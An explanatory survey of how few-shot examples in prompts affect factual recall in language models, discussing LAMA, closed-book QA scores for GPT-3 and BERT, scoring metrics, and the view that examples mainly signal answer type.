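# Few-shot examples and factual recall in large language models

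## Factual recall from examples and how it is measured

In research on large language models, factual recall means producing a correct fact from what the model stored in training, without a document to read it from. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the weights come to store many facts about the world as well as grammar and style. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. A user can draw on this knowledge with a plain question, or can first put a few solved examples of the same kind in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The examples often raise the share of correct answers, though it is not obvious why, since an example that gives Barack Obama's birthplace contains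 no information about where Steve Jobs was born.

Testing recall over thousands of facts requires a uniform format. Most studies use the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Einstein, birth year, 1879). Public databases such as Wikidata hold millions of facts in this form, and a short program can turn each one into a question. Some facts don't fit the form well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as a proposition that links two entities, however complicated the link, and takes its facts from Wikipedia pages, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

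Calderon and colleagues also separate storing a fact from recalling it. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply a missing name more than half the time when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that name, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question at its end. They count it as known only if the model answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. The questions use two wordings and ask in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and who first played at the Boardwalk. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights, and the model may recall it with a different prompt.

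Putting solved examples in a language model's prompt can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model reads an instruction, some examples, or both, and continues the pattern by predicting what comes next. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit). Papers also call an example a case, a demonstration or a shot.

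"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises a pattern from training. They also pointed out that a request without examples can be unfair even to a person. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" does not know which columns to include, and one finished table would show them without teaching them anything about sprinting.

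### Three ways to extract a fact

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways of getting a fact out of a model, using Steve Jobs's birthplace as the example. It mainly tests BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides.

A direct prompt gives the model only the subject and words expressing the relation, as in "Steve Jobs was born in ___," where the expected answer is California. Case-based analogy puts solved examples of the same relation before that sentence, as in "Obama was born in Hawaii. Steve Jobs was born in ___." Inference from added context instead puts a passage about the subject before it, such as "Jobs lives in California." For this last method, Cao and colleagues followed *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) and used the opening paragraph of a document that a search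 program had found for the query.

An added passage can cause answer leakage, which means that the prompt contains the correct answer or text from which a reader could work it out. For example, the sentence about where Jobs lives contains the word "California", which a model can copy without having stored anything about his birth. Case-based analogy can also leak the answer if the example happens to be another person from California, and Cao and colleagues excluded such examples.

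The term case-based analogy brings to mind case-based reasoning, an older approach in artificial intelligence. *A Simple Approach to Case-Based Reasoning in Knowledge Bases* (Das, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program using this approach retrieves similar solved problems, reuses their solutions, revises them to fit the new problem, and retains the result for later.

### Tests and measures

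Much of the early evidence comes from LAMA ("language model analysis"), a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues assembled from several collections of facts in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Its largest part has 34,039 Wikidata triples in 41 relations. For each relation the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [answer]", blanked out the answer, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. Every answer is a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit.

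The main score is precision at 1, the share of facts for which the correct answer ranks first. For a set T of facts it is

P@1 = (number of facts in T whose top-ranked answer is correct) / |T|

and LAMA averages this over relations. Precision at 10 counts a success if the correct answer is anywhere in the top ten. BERT's larger version reached 32.3% at 1, about 60% at 10 and about 80% at 100.

Petroni and colleagues also scored a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most frequent answer. It got 22%, compared with BERT's 32.3%. A model could therefore get much of BERT's score by learning which answers are common, without knowing anything about the people and places in the questions. *BEAR* (2024), a later test designed to fix LAMA's flaws, identifies the same problem in LAMA, where a single answer covers more than half of the facts in some relations.

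Other features of LAMA lower scores. Each relation has only one template, and a different wording sometimes works better, so Petroni and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. When a question has several true answers, LAMA removes the other valid answers from the ranking where the data list them, but *BEAR* objects that the test still expects exactly one. For "Germany shares a border with ___", the expected answer is Poland, and a model that answers Denmark gets no credit. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and only 24.3% on relations where many subjects pair with many answers, and some of that gap may come from how answers are scored.

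Closed-book question answering uses ordinary questions instead of templates. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task by analogy with an exam taken without the textbook. They took questions from quiz sites and web searches, withheld the accompanying documents, and scored answers by exact match. This method converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and accepts the answer only if the two strings are then identical.

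Exact match is a harsh rule. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that it had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Another 20 answers differed from the reference only in phrasing (one gave the actress Kate Mulgrew's full name instead of "Kate Mulgrew"), 20 were correct but missing from the answer key, and 17 were responses to questions that can't be answered without knowing the date or article they refer to. The phrasing differences matter most for research on examples in prompts, because a few examples with short answers can teach a model to write "Kate Mulgrew", which raises its exact-match score even though it has recalled nothing new.

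Recent tests mostly use a second language model to grade answers, since it can recognize when two phrasings mean the same thing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, each with one indisputable answer. A response counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of these questions, which models are meant to answer without tools. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) narrows the task further, defining direct factual recall as zero-shot, closed-book answering of single-fact questions, with an instruction to give a short answer and no intermediate reasoning.

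Multiple choice removes format from the measurement entirely. *BEAR* completes a sentence with each option and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the resulting sentences. In its illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" gets a log-likelihood of −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan and −9.8 for Buenos Aires (closer to zero is more probable). *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) likewise restricts the candidates to the right type, and found this better suited to probing knowledge than ranking the whole vocabulary.

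In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) test a model's recall of a fact with 100 candidate answers, the correct one and 99 taken from other facts with the same relation. If the fact is a birth year, for example, every candidate is a year. Each candidate's score is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The highest-scoring candidate counts as the model's answer, and random guessing would be correct 1% of the time.

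The test format can affect measured accuracy as much as the prompt does. Using the same four models and the same human-written prompts, Wu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.45 when the correct answer had to appear in freely generated text, and 0.71 under multiple choice. Part of the difference must arise because any list of options helps, and part because the models could pick out some answers that they did not produce in the expected form.

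Pass@k measures what a model can reach in several attempts. Someone samples k answers to the same question, and the question counts as solved if at least one is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it, for computer programs. Draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

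averaged over questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one sample in ten is correct, then pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of the k attempts, and a user with a factual question has no oracle. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) still uses pass@k for closed-book facts, with k up to 100, to test whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. A model that guesses among seven continents will soon hit the right one, so Gekhman and colleagues restricted the part of their test built from question templates to relations with many possible answers.

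### Splitting accuracy into type and choice

To answer a factual question correctly, a model has to produce the right kind of thing (a city, a year, a religion) and then the right member of that kind. Since a correct answer is always of the right type, accuracy splits exactly into two factors:

P(correct) = P(right type) × P(correct given right type)

BERT failed the LAMA prompt "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___". The correct answer is the Philippines, and the model's top five were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. "Created in" can introduce a city, a country or a month. For such cases, Cao and colleagues use in-type rank, which is the correct answer's rank among candidates of the right type. The Philippines ranks second overall but first among countries. An example about another programme, with a country as its answer, could move the Philippines to the top overall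 without improving the model's recall of this fact.

Suppose examples raise a model's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.36. The numbers in this table are invented, and every row with examples is consistent with that gain.

| | Right type | Correct given right type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Examples improve type only | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Examples improve choice only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
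| Examples improve type and harm choice | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, so a study has to measure type and choice separately. The conditional factor, which is the share of right-type answers that are correct, can still mislead. For example, a model might give 60 answers of the right type to 100 questions, with 30 of them correct. If examples bring 12 more answers to the right type but all 12 are wrong, the conditional factor falls from 0.50 to 0.42, although the model chooses no worse than before on any question. In-type rank avoids this problem because it can be computed for every question, whatever the model's top answer was.

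The split between type and choice also depends on how narrowly the types are defined. Cao and colleagues take all of a relation's answers in LAMA, trace each one up through Wikidata's categories (Chicago is a big city, and a big city is a city), and use the narrowest category that covers more than 80% of them. Asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna highest, and Florence is correct. The preference for Italian cities counts as success at choosing within the type if the type is "city", but as success at identifying the type if it is "Italian city", in which case the model has shown less ability to choose.

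Researchers disagree about which factor examples affect, and how. Cao and colleagues concluded from their experiments on BERT that examples indicate only the type and format of the answer. Another view is that examples identify which stored relation the model should look up, giving it access to facts that a direct prompt fails to elicit. A third is that examples supply useful content, such as related facts that make the correct answer easier to retrieve.

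## What GPT-3's scores showed about examples

All three views start from GPT-3's 2020 scores with and without examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of similar design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. They tested the models on more than two dozen datasets with no example, one example and several, without updating the weights.

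For each test question, the researchers drew examples at random from the task's training set, whereas later work picked examples that resembled the question. The prompt had to fit into 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. Factual questions are short, so there was room for 64 questions with answers. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where a dataset had separate development questions, the researchers tried several numbers of examples on those and used whichever number scored best in the final test.

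### Scores on factual questions

GPT-3 was tested on three closed-book question sets: TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions. TriviaQA collects questions from quiz-league websites. The other two consist of queries that people typed into search engines, with answers from the database Freebase for WebQuestions and from Wikipedia articles for Natural Questions. Each question appeared in the prompt between "Q:" and "A:". In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained nothing else, so it did not indicate how long an answer should be or what form it should take.

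| Percentage correct | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B + SSM, fine-tuned | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with documents | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

The last three rows show earlier systems that Brown and colleagues used for comparison. T5-11B is an 11-billion-parameter Google model that Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned, meaning they changed its weights by training it further on each dataset's questions and answers. SSM (salient span masking) is an extra training stage in which the model restores names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searches 21 million documents before answering, so it is not a closed-book system.

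On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 without any examples and equalled RAG with one example. On WebQuestions, it was far behind without examples, but with 64 it beat the plain T5. A later version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues lowers the WebQuestions score of T5 with SSM to 40.8, which would put GPT-3 slightly ahead of that model too.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of examples, because GPT-3 has about 16 times as many parameters as T5-11B. Fine-tuning also lets a model learn answers that recur in the test set, and a 64-example prompt contains few of them. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) report in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* that 27.5% of WebQuestions test questions have a close equivalent in the training set, and 59.3% have an answer that also occurs there. When they fine-tuned a smaller model,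 BART, on WebQuestions, 604 of its 609 correct answers were also answers to training questions.

### Why WebQuestions gained most

With 64 examples in the prompt instead of none, GPT-3's score rose by 6.9 points on TriviaQA, 15.3 on Natural Questions and 27.1 on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that WebQuestions gained most because its questions, or the style of its answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. They give a similar explanation for Natural Questions, and add that its detailed questions about Wikipedia may have tested the limits of what GPT-3 could store.

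Part of the difference is that GPT-3 already answered most TriviaQA questions correctly without examples, which left less room to improve. Adding examples reduced errors by 19% on TriviaQA, 18% on Natural Questions and 32% on WebQuestions, so by this measure only WebQuestions stands out.

The researchers favour an explanation based on format rather than knowledge. One WebQuestions item, for example, asks what school Burne Hogarth established (the School of Visual Arts). Sixty-four random questions about other people and places contain no information about Hogarth, so if GPT-3 answers correctly only when it has examples, the fact was probably already in its weights. The examples could hardly have identified the relation either, since the question itself already states it. Every case in the prompt about Obama and Steve Jobs concerns a birthplace, but a random draw from WebQuestions mixes many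 relations. The 64 pairs do share the dataset's way of asking and answering questions.

Answer leakage is too rare to explain much of the gain. The prompt includes 64 of WebQuestions' 3,778 training questions, so any given one has about a 1.7% chance of appearing. In the test set, 27.5% of questions have an equivalent training question. If each had only one, the prompt would include it for about 0.5% of all test questions. Examples about something else could still contain a common answer by chance, and the published scores don't show how often that happened.

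*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports the same test for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. On Natural Questions, Gopher scored 10.1% with no examples, 20.1% with one, 24.5% with five and 28.2% with 64. Five examples thus produced about four fifths of the total gain. This also fits a format explanation, since a handful of examples is enough to show that answers should be short. If random examples helped mainly because one occasionally contained a relevant fact, the gain should grow more nearly in proportion to their number.

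Even with 64 examples, Gopher tended to add extra information to its answers, and many of its correct answers got no credit. For instance, it gave the period of the precession of the Earth's axis as 25,700 years, but the answer key had 26,000.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) made a more direct measurement in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They gave 301 questions from the Natural Questions dataset to InstructGPT, a model derived from GPT-3 and trained to follow instructions, and scored its answers both by exact match and by hand.

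| InstructGPT, 301 questions | No examples | 64 random examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 | 21.3 |
| Human judgement | 71.4 | 75.8 | 4.4 |

About four fifths of the gain disappeared when people judged whether the answers were right. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which are marked wrong under exact match even when they contain the correct answer. The remaining 4.4 points of the gain amount to 13 questions, so chance could account for much of it.

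That proportion should not be applied directly to GPT-3. InstructGPT had been trained to respond to a bare question, though it did so in full sentences, whereas the original GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. On the web, the text after a question may be another question, a joke or a wrong answer. Examples with correct answers might make a correct answer a more likely continuation, which would improve recall and not just wording. Brown and colleagues did not have people regrade GPT-3's answers, so the size of any such effect in their scores is unknown.

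### Other tasks that did and did not gain

Examples conveyed a format most clearly on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence must end after one word, so a model that simply continues the text gives some probability to longer continuations that would also make sense. The researchers therefore rewrote the examples as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with a gap at the end of each passage and the missing word after an arrow.

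| Score | No examples | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions, multiple choice) | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Winogrande (harder pronoun puzzles) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

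GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. An appendix reports that GPT-3 scored 77.8 when the examples had no blanks, barely above its zero-shot score of 76.2. Examples therefore added little until their layout showed that exactly one word was missing.

Translation also improved a lot. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the output matches a human translation. The average across six language pairs rose from 22.0 with no examples to 29.6 with one and 33.8 with 64. Some of the gain may come from the prompt's wording, which changed along with the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt used the question "What is the {language} translation of" followed by a sentence, while the other prompts put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation.

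How much examples help a model on a task depends largely on how it gives its answer. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), which repeats GPT-3's set-up on a different kind of model, divides the question-answering tasks into those where the model generates text (TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions) and those where it ranks options (ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, a test of physical common sense). A model that ranks options can't give an answer of the wrong type or length, so examples have one less kind of error to correct. Examples raised GPT-3's scores by 6.9 to 27.1 points on the generating tasks, and by between almost nothing (ARC Challenge) and 7.8 points (OpenBookQA) on the ranking tasks.

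However, scores rose by more than seven points on OpenBookQA and Winogrande, although the model only had to choose between given options. GPT-3's score also rose from 53.7% to 65.2% on a set of multiple-choice analogy problems from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Examples must have improved the choice itself in these tasks. They may have done so by showing what kind of problem it was, since the wording "lull is to trust as" is unusual to a reader who has never seen an SAT analogy.

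Winograd scores may have stayed flat because they started high, but ARC Challenge scores also stayed flat despite having plenty of room to improve. The most informative failure is WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is about chance, and rewording the task several ways did not help. Without examples, the seven smaller models scored exactly zero. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so these models probably gave neither answer. If the largest model had the same problem, examples got it to answer "yes" or "no" every time, but it still chose between them no better than chance.

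Examples seem to help most when the model already has the knowledge or skill a task requires, but the bare prompt doesn't make clear how to use it. WebQuestions met both conditions. GPT-3 apparently lacked the skill needed for WiC, while the Winograd task was apparently clear enough without examples.

### Larger models

Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, and they took this as a possible sign that larger models learn better from a prompt. The closed-book test results only partly support this. Each cell gives the score without examples, the score with 64, and the difference.

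| Parameters | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 → 7.0 (+2.8) | 1.8 → 5.5 (+3.7) | 0.6 → 1.7 (+1.1) |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 → 32.1 (+12.4) | 4.6 → 19.6 (+15.0) | 4.4 → 9.7 (+5.3) |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 → 42.3 (+11.0) | 7.9 → 24.8 (+16.9) | 6.0 → 13.2 (+7.2) |
| 13 billion | 41.8 → 57.5 (+15.7) | 8.2 → 33.5 (+25.3) | 7.8 → 21.0 (+13.2) |
| 175 billion | 64.3 → 71.2 (+6.9) | 14.4 → 41.5 (+27.1) | 14.6 → 29.9 (+15.3) |

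On WebQuestions, the zero-shot score hardly changed between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, while the score with examples rose by almost nine points. The larger model could evidently answer many more of the questions, but without examples it did not produce those answers in a form that earned credit. The zero-shot scores alone would therefore have greatly understated how much knowledge the larger model had gained.

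On TriviaQA, by contrast, the gain from examples reached 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters and then fell to 6.9 in the largest model, because the zero-shot score jumped by 22.5 points. TriviaQA's leniency about phrasing can't explain the small gain, because the scoring was equally lenient for the 13-billion-parameter model. (For a question about Marcel Duchamp, it accepts more than a dozen strings, including "R. Mutt" and "Duchampian".) Perhaps the largest model had learned from enough quizzes to recognise a quiz question without examples. Its training data may also have included some of these particular questions.

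### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3 was trained largely on web pages, which can contain test questions and their answers. The researchers tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they searched the training data for runs of words from each test question and compared scores on questions with and without a match.

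For TriviaQA, Brown and colleagues looked for runs of ten words shared with the training data and flagged 1,390 of 7,993 questions. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 70.8% on the flagged questions and 71.3% on the rest. On WebQuestions it scored 41.6% and 41.5%. The difference was larger on Natural Questions, with 32.7% on the flagged questions and 29.8% on the rest, but only 52 questions were flagged. If the model had memorised the flagged answers, it should have done clearly better on them. However, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the unflagged questions may happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation.

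The search would also have missed any question that was worded differently on the web. People rewrite and reuse quiz questions, so GPT-3's training data may have included reworded versions of some of the 83% of TriviaQA questions that had no ten-word match. If it included many of them, the 64.3% zero-shot score partly reflects training on versions of the test questions.

Contamination matters less for the effect of examples than for the absolute scores, because a memorised answer could raise the score with or without examples. Contamination could still shrink the gain if GPT-3 had memorised some answers so well that it got them right without examples. Comparing flagged and unflagged questions can't show whether this happened, because the comparison covers only the scores with examples.

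### Teaching a task or identifying one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its examples or only recognises one it learned in training, and they described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a new skill from scratch. They expected the answer to differ between tasks, and thought that translation must be learned in training.

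The researchers' best evidence for real learning comes from artificial word puzzles. In one, the model had to remove the random spaces and punctuation marks inserted between a word's letters, turning "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" into "reciprocal". GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. Such strings are unlikely to occur often in ordinary text, and the researchers concluded that the model appears to learn the task from the prompt, although they could not be certain. When the task was to reverse a word, GPT-3 solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, however many examples it had.

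In these puzzles, a model can work out from a few examples that it should delete the stray characters, and the same rule solves every new case. Recalling a fact is different because no rule leads from Burne Hogarth's name to the School of Visual Arts, so the model must have stored that connection before it saw the prompt.

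## The view that examples only signal the type of answer

GPT-3 must have stored Burne Hogarth's school before it saw any prompt, so the examples may only have shown it what an answer should look like. Cao and colleagues make the strongest case for this explanation, using BERT. They start with prompts that contain no examples, because examples can only correct faults that those prompts have.

### Bias in direct prompts

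Because a model can score well on LAMA by favouring common answers, Cao and colleagues built a second test set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but evenly spread answers. For each relation, they sampled facts from Wikidata, counted how often each answer occurred, and found the median count. They dropped answers that occurred less often than the median and kept only the median number of facts for each remaining answer. Each birthplace in WIKI-UNI, for example, is therefore the correct answer to the same number of questions.

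If BERT looked up each fact separately, its answers on WIKI-UNI should be spread out too. They were almost as concentrated as on LAMA.

| Average over relations, BERT-large (%) | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Questions covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Precision at 1 | 30.36 | 16.47 |

BERT also tended to predict the same answers on both sets. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its two distributions of predictions was above 0.8. This held whether the templates were written by people, mined from text, or found by automatic search.

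Next, the researchers removed the subject, so that BERT had to complete "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for real subjects. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", meaning that the template largely determines which answers are likely and the subject shifts the predictions somewhat.

A template could score higher on LAMA without expressing the relation better. For the relation "work location", the hand-written template "[subject] used to work in [answer]" scored 11.01%, while "[subject] was born in [answer]" scored 40.25%. The second template expresses the wrong relation, but it tends to produce answers closer to the ones common in LAMA.

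The drop from 30.36 to 16.47 reflects more than guessing. WIKI-UNI takes its facts at random from Wikidata, and many of its subjects may be too obscure for BERT to have learned anything about them. If a model has learned nothing about a subject, it can base its answer on little besides the template.

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for caution. It measures how well a model would do if it always gave the answer that the template alone made most likely. With hand-written templates, this scored only 5.2% on LAMA, while the smaller version of BERT scored 37.1% when it was also given the subject. The subject therefore contributed to most of the correct answers, through either stored facts or clues such as a person's name.

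Xu and colleagues also showed that the bias goes beyond type. When they restricted models to candidates of the right type, the gap between the two test sets remained. BERT-large scored 38.7% on LAMA and 22.6% on WIKI-UNI. Llama 2 7B, a GPT-style model from 2023, scored 51.9% and 27.5%. They then subtracted the model's internal representation of the subjectless prompt from that of the full prompt. This raised Llama 2's score on WIKI-UNI to 31.9% and lowered its LAMA score to 48.4%, so part of the original LAMA score came from a bias that happened to match the test.

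Newer models still favor well-known answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 67.3% correctly when the wrong options were all less famous than the right one, and 58.7% when they were all more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.4%, but the accuracy of several smaller models hardly changed. The paper's main result, a strong correlation between choosing famous options and being wrong, is less informative because any wrong answer is more famous than the right one when the right one is the least famous option.

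A direct prompt can therefore elicit the wrong type of answer, or it can favour some answers of the right type regardless of the subject. Examples might correct either fault.

### Adding ten examples

For each LAMA question, Cao and colleagues drew ten random facts with the same relation, wrote them out in the same template, and placed them before the question. They rejected any example that contained the correct answer, since they had found that added passages help mainly by leaking the answer. With the examples, BERT's precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. Its answers changed from wrong to right on 11.81% of all questions and from right to wrong on 5.94%.

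To find out whether the type or the choice had improved, the researchers used the types they had inferred from Wikidata. A relation's type is the narrowest category that covers more than 80% of its answers. For example, if six of a relation's ten answers are big cities, three are smaller cities and one is a state, the type is "city", which covers 90% of the answers, because "big city" covers only 60%.

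The researchers could then count how often BERT's top answer had the right type, and check whether answers that went from wrong to right had also changed type. Four of the 41 relations show how much the results vary.

| Relation | Inferred type | Change in precision (points) | Change in right-type answers (points) | Corrected answers that changed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | sovereign state | +43.37 | +84.16 | 100% |
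| Work location | city | +26.10 | +70.55 | 85% |
| Languages spoken | Indo-European languages | +9.91 | −0.93 | 11% |
| Place of birth | city | −6.25 | +4.34 | 14% |

The results for citizenship fit the type view almost perfectly. The hand-written template, "[subject] is [answer] citizen", prompts for an adjective such as "American", but the correct answers in LAMA are country names, and BERT got every question wrong. Adding ten examples raised its precision to 43.37%. With the mined template "[subject] returned to [answer]", BERT reached 43.58% without any examples. That template prompts for a place name but doesn't mention citizenship, so it is hard to argue that the ten examples helped by making the relation clear.

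The result for work location is similar. Ten examples raised precision to about 37%, still below the 40.25% for the template about where someone was born.

Religion gained 33.20 points in this experiment, and Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, attribute the gain to grammar. LAMA's template, "[subject] is affiliated with the [answer] religion", needs an adjective such as "Christian" or "Islamic", but the answer key has the nouns "Christianity" and "Islam". In their own tests on BERT-large, five examples raised precision on this relation by 70 points. BERT could apparently identify many of these religions without examples, but the adjectives didn't count as correct answers.

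Five such relations account for about 5.1 of the 5.9 points of average gain. These are "named after", citizenship, position held, religion and work location, which improved the most. Of the other 36 relations, 20 improved and 16 got worse, and these changes almost cancel out.

Type information can also help BERT without examples. When Xu and colleagues restricted BERT-large to candidates of the right type, it scored 38.7% with the hand-written templates, compared with 36.23% for ten examples and no restriction. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their data slightly differently, but removing candidates of the wrong type seems to help at least as much as adding ten random examples.

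### Rank within the type

The decisive test uses in-type rank, the correct answer's position among candidates of the right type. If examples only signal the type, they should move the correct answer up the full list of candidates but not up this shorter list. If they give BERT better access to stored facts, the correct answer should usually rise in both lists.

After Cao and colleagues added examples, the correct answer's rank among candidates of the same type rose for 33.05% of questions, stayed the same for 35.47% and fell for 31.47%. They also computed the mean reciprocal rank within the type, which scores each question 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the scores. It rose only from 0.491 to 0.494. They concluded that examples help BERT recognise the type but do little to help it pick the right answer within that type.

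They repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-large, a similar model, and reached the same conclusion. Adding examples raised its precision from 23.65% to 29.78%. Without examples, it gave an answer of the right type only 51% of the time, compared with 68% for BERT, which partly explains its lower starting score.

The test is strong evidence that type guidance causes most of the average gain, but weaker evidence that examples do nothing else. In-type rank changed for almost two thirds of the questions, improving about as often as it worsened, so examples clearly affect the choice within the type. An average near zero could result from examples helping BERT choose for some relations and hurting it for others.

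The table of relations contains signs of both. For languages spoken, precision rose by almost ten points while slightly fewer answers had the right type. About nine in ten corrected answers had the same type as the wrong answers they replaced, so examples apparently helped BERT choose between languages. Cao and colleagues themselves mention another exception, which they call surface form guidance. In a few relations, the answer is often part of the subject's name, as with Apple and the Apple Watch, and examples can reveal that pattern, which helps a model choose the right company without recalling anything about it.

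With examples, BERT named cities more often when asked for places of birth but was right less often, and every answer that went from right to wrong was still a city. Adolphs and colleagues found the same on a separate set of birthplaces, where ten random examples lowered BERT-large's precision from 16.1% to 11.5%. They suspect that BERT had been guessing from names, such as giving anyone with an Italian-sounding name an Italian birthplace, and that the examples disrupted these guesses.

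If so, a fall in in-type rank need not mean that the model has lost access to a fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts such as names or prompt bias. In-type rank does not distinguish shortcuts from real recall, so examples could improve recall while spoiling lucky guesses, leaving the average unchanged.

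### Limits of the experiment

Many of the 41 relations share a type. Seven have the type "city", including place of birth, place of death, work location and headquarters. When examples change BERT's answer from a month to a city, they may signal "city" directly, or they may show that the question is about a workplace, which implies that the answer is a city. The count of right-type answers can't distinguish these explanations.

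In-type rank can partly distinguish them. If the examples shift a model from predicting birthplaces to predicting workplaces, the correct city should rise in rank among cities. However, LAMA's templates already state the relation in words, so in most cases the examples had little left to clarify. The result therefore provides little evidence about prompts that don't state the relation.

Some of the inferred types are very broad. For "named after", the algorithm assigned the type "physical object", and precision rose by 68 points as nearly all of BERT's answers became physical objects. That category includes many kinds of thing that could not plausibly be correct, so choosing an answer within it still involves working out what kind of thing the question is about. The 80% threshold is a separate problem because it allows up to a fifth of a relation's correct answers to fall outside the inferred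 type.

LAMA includes only single-token answers, so it also excludes most small towns and little-known people. Examples might help more with rare answers, which a model is less likely to produce by default, but this experiment could not show that.

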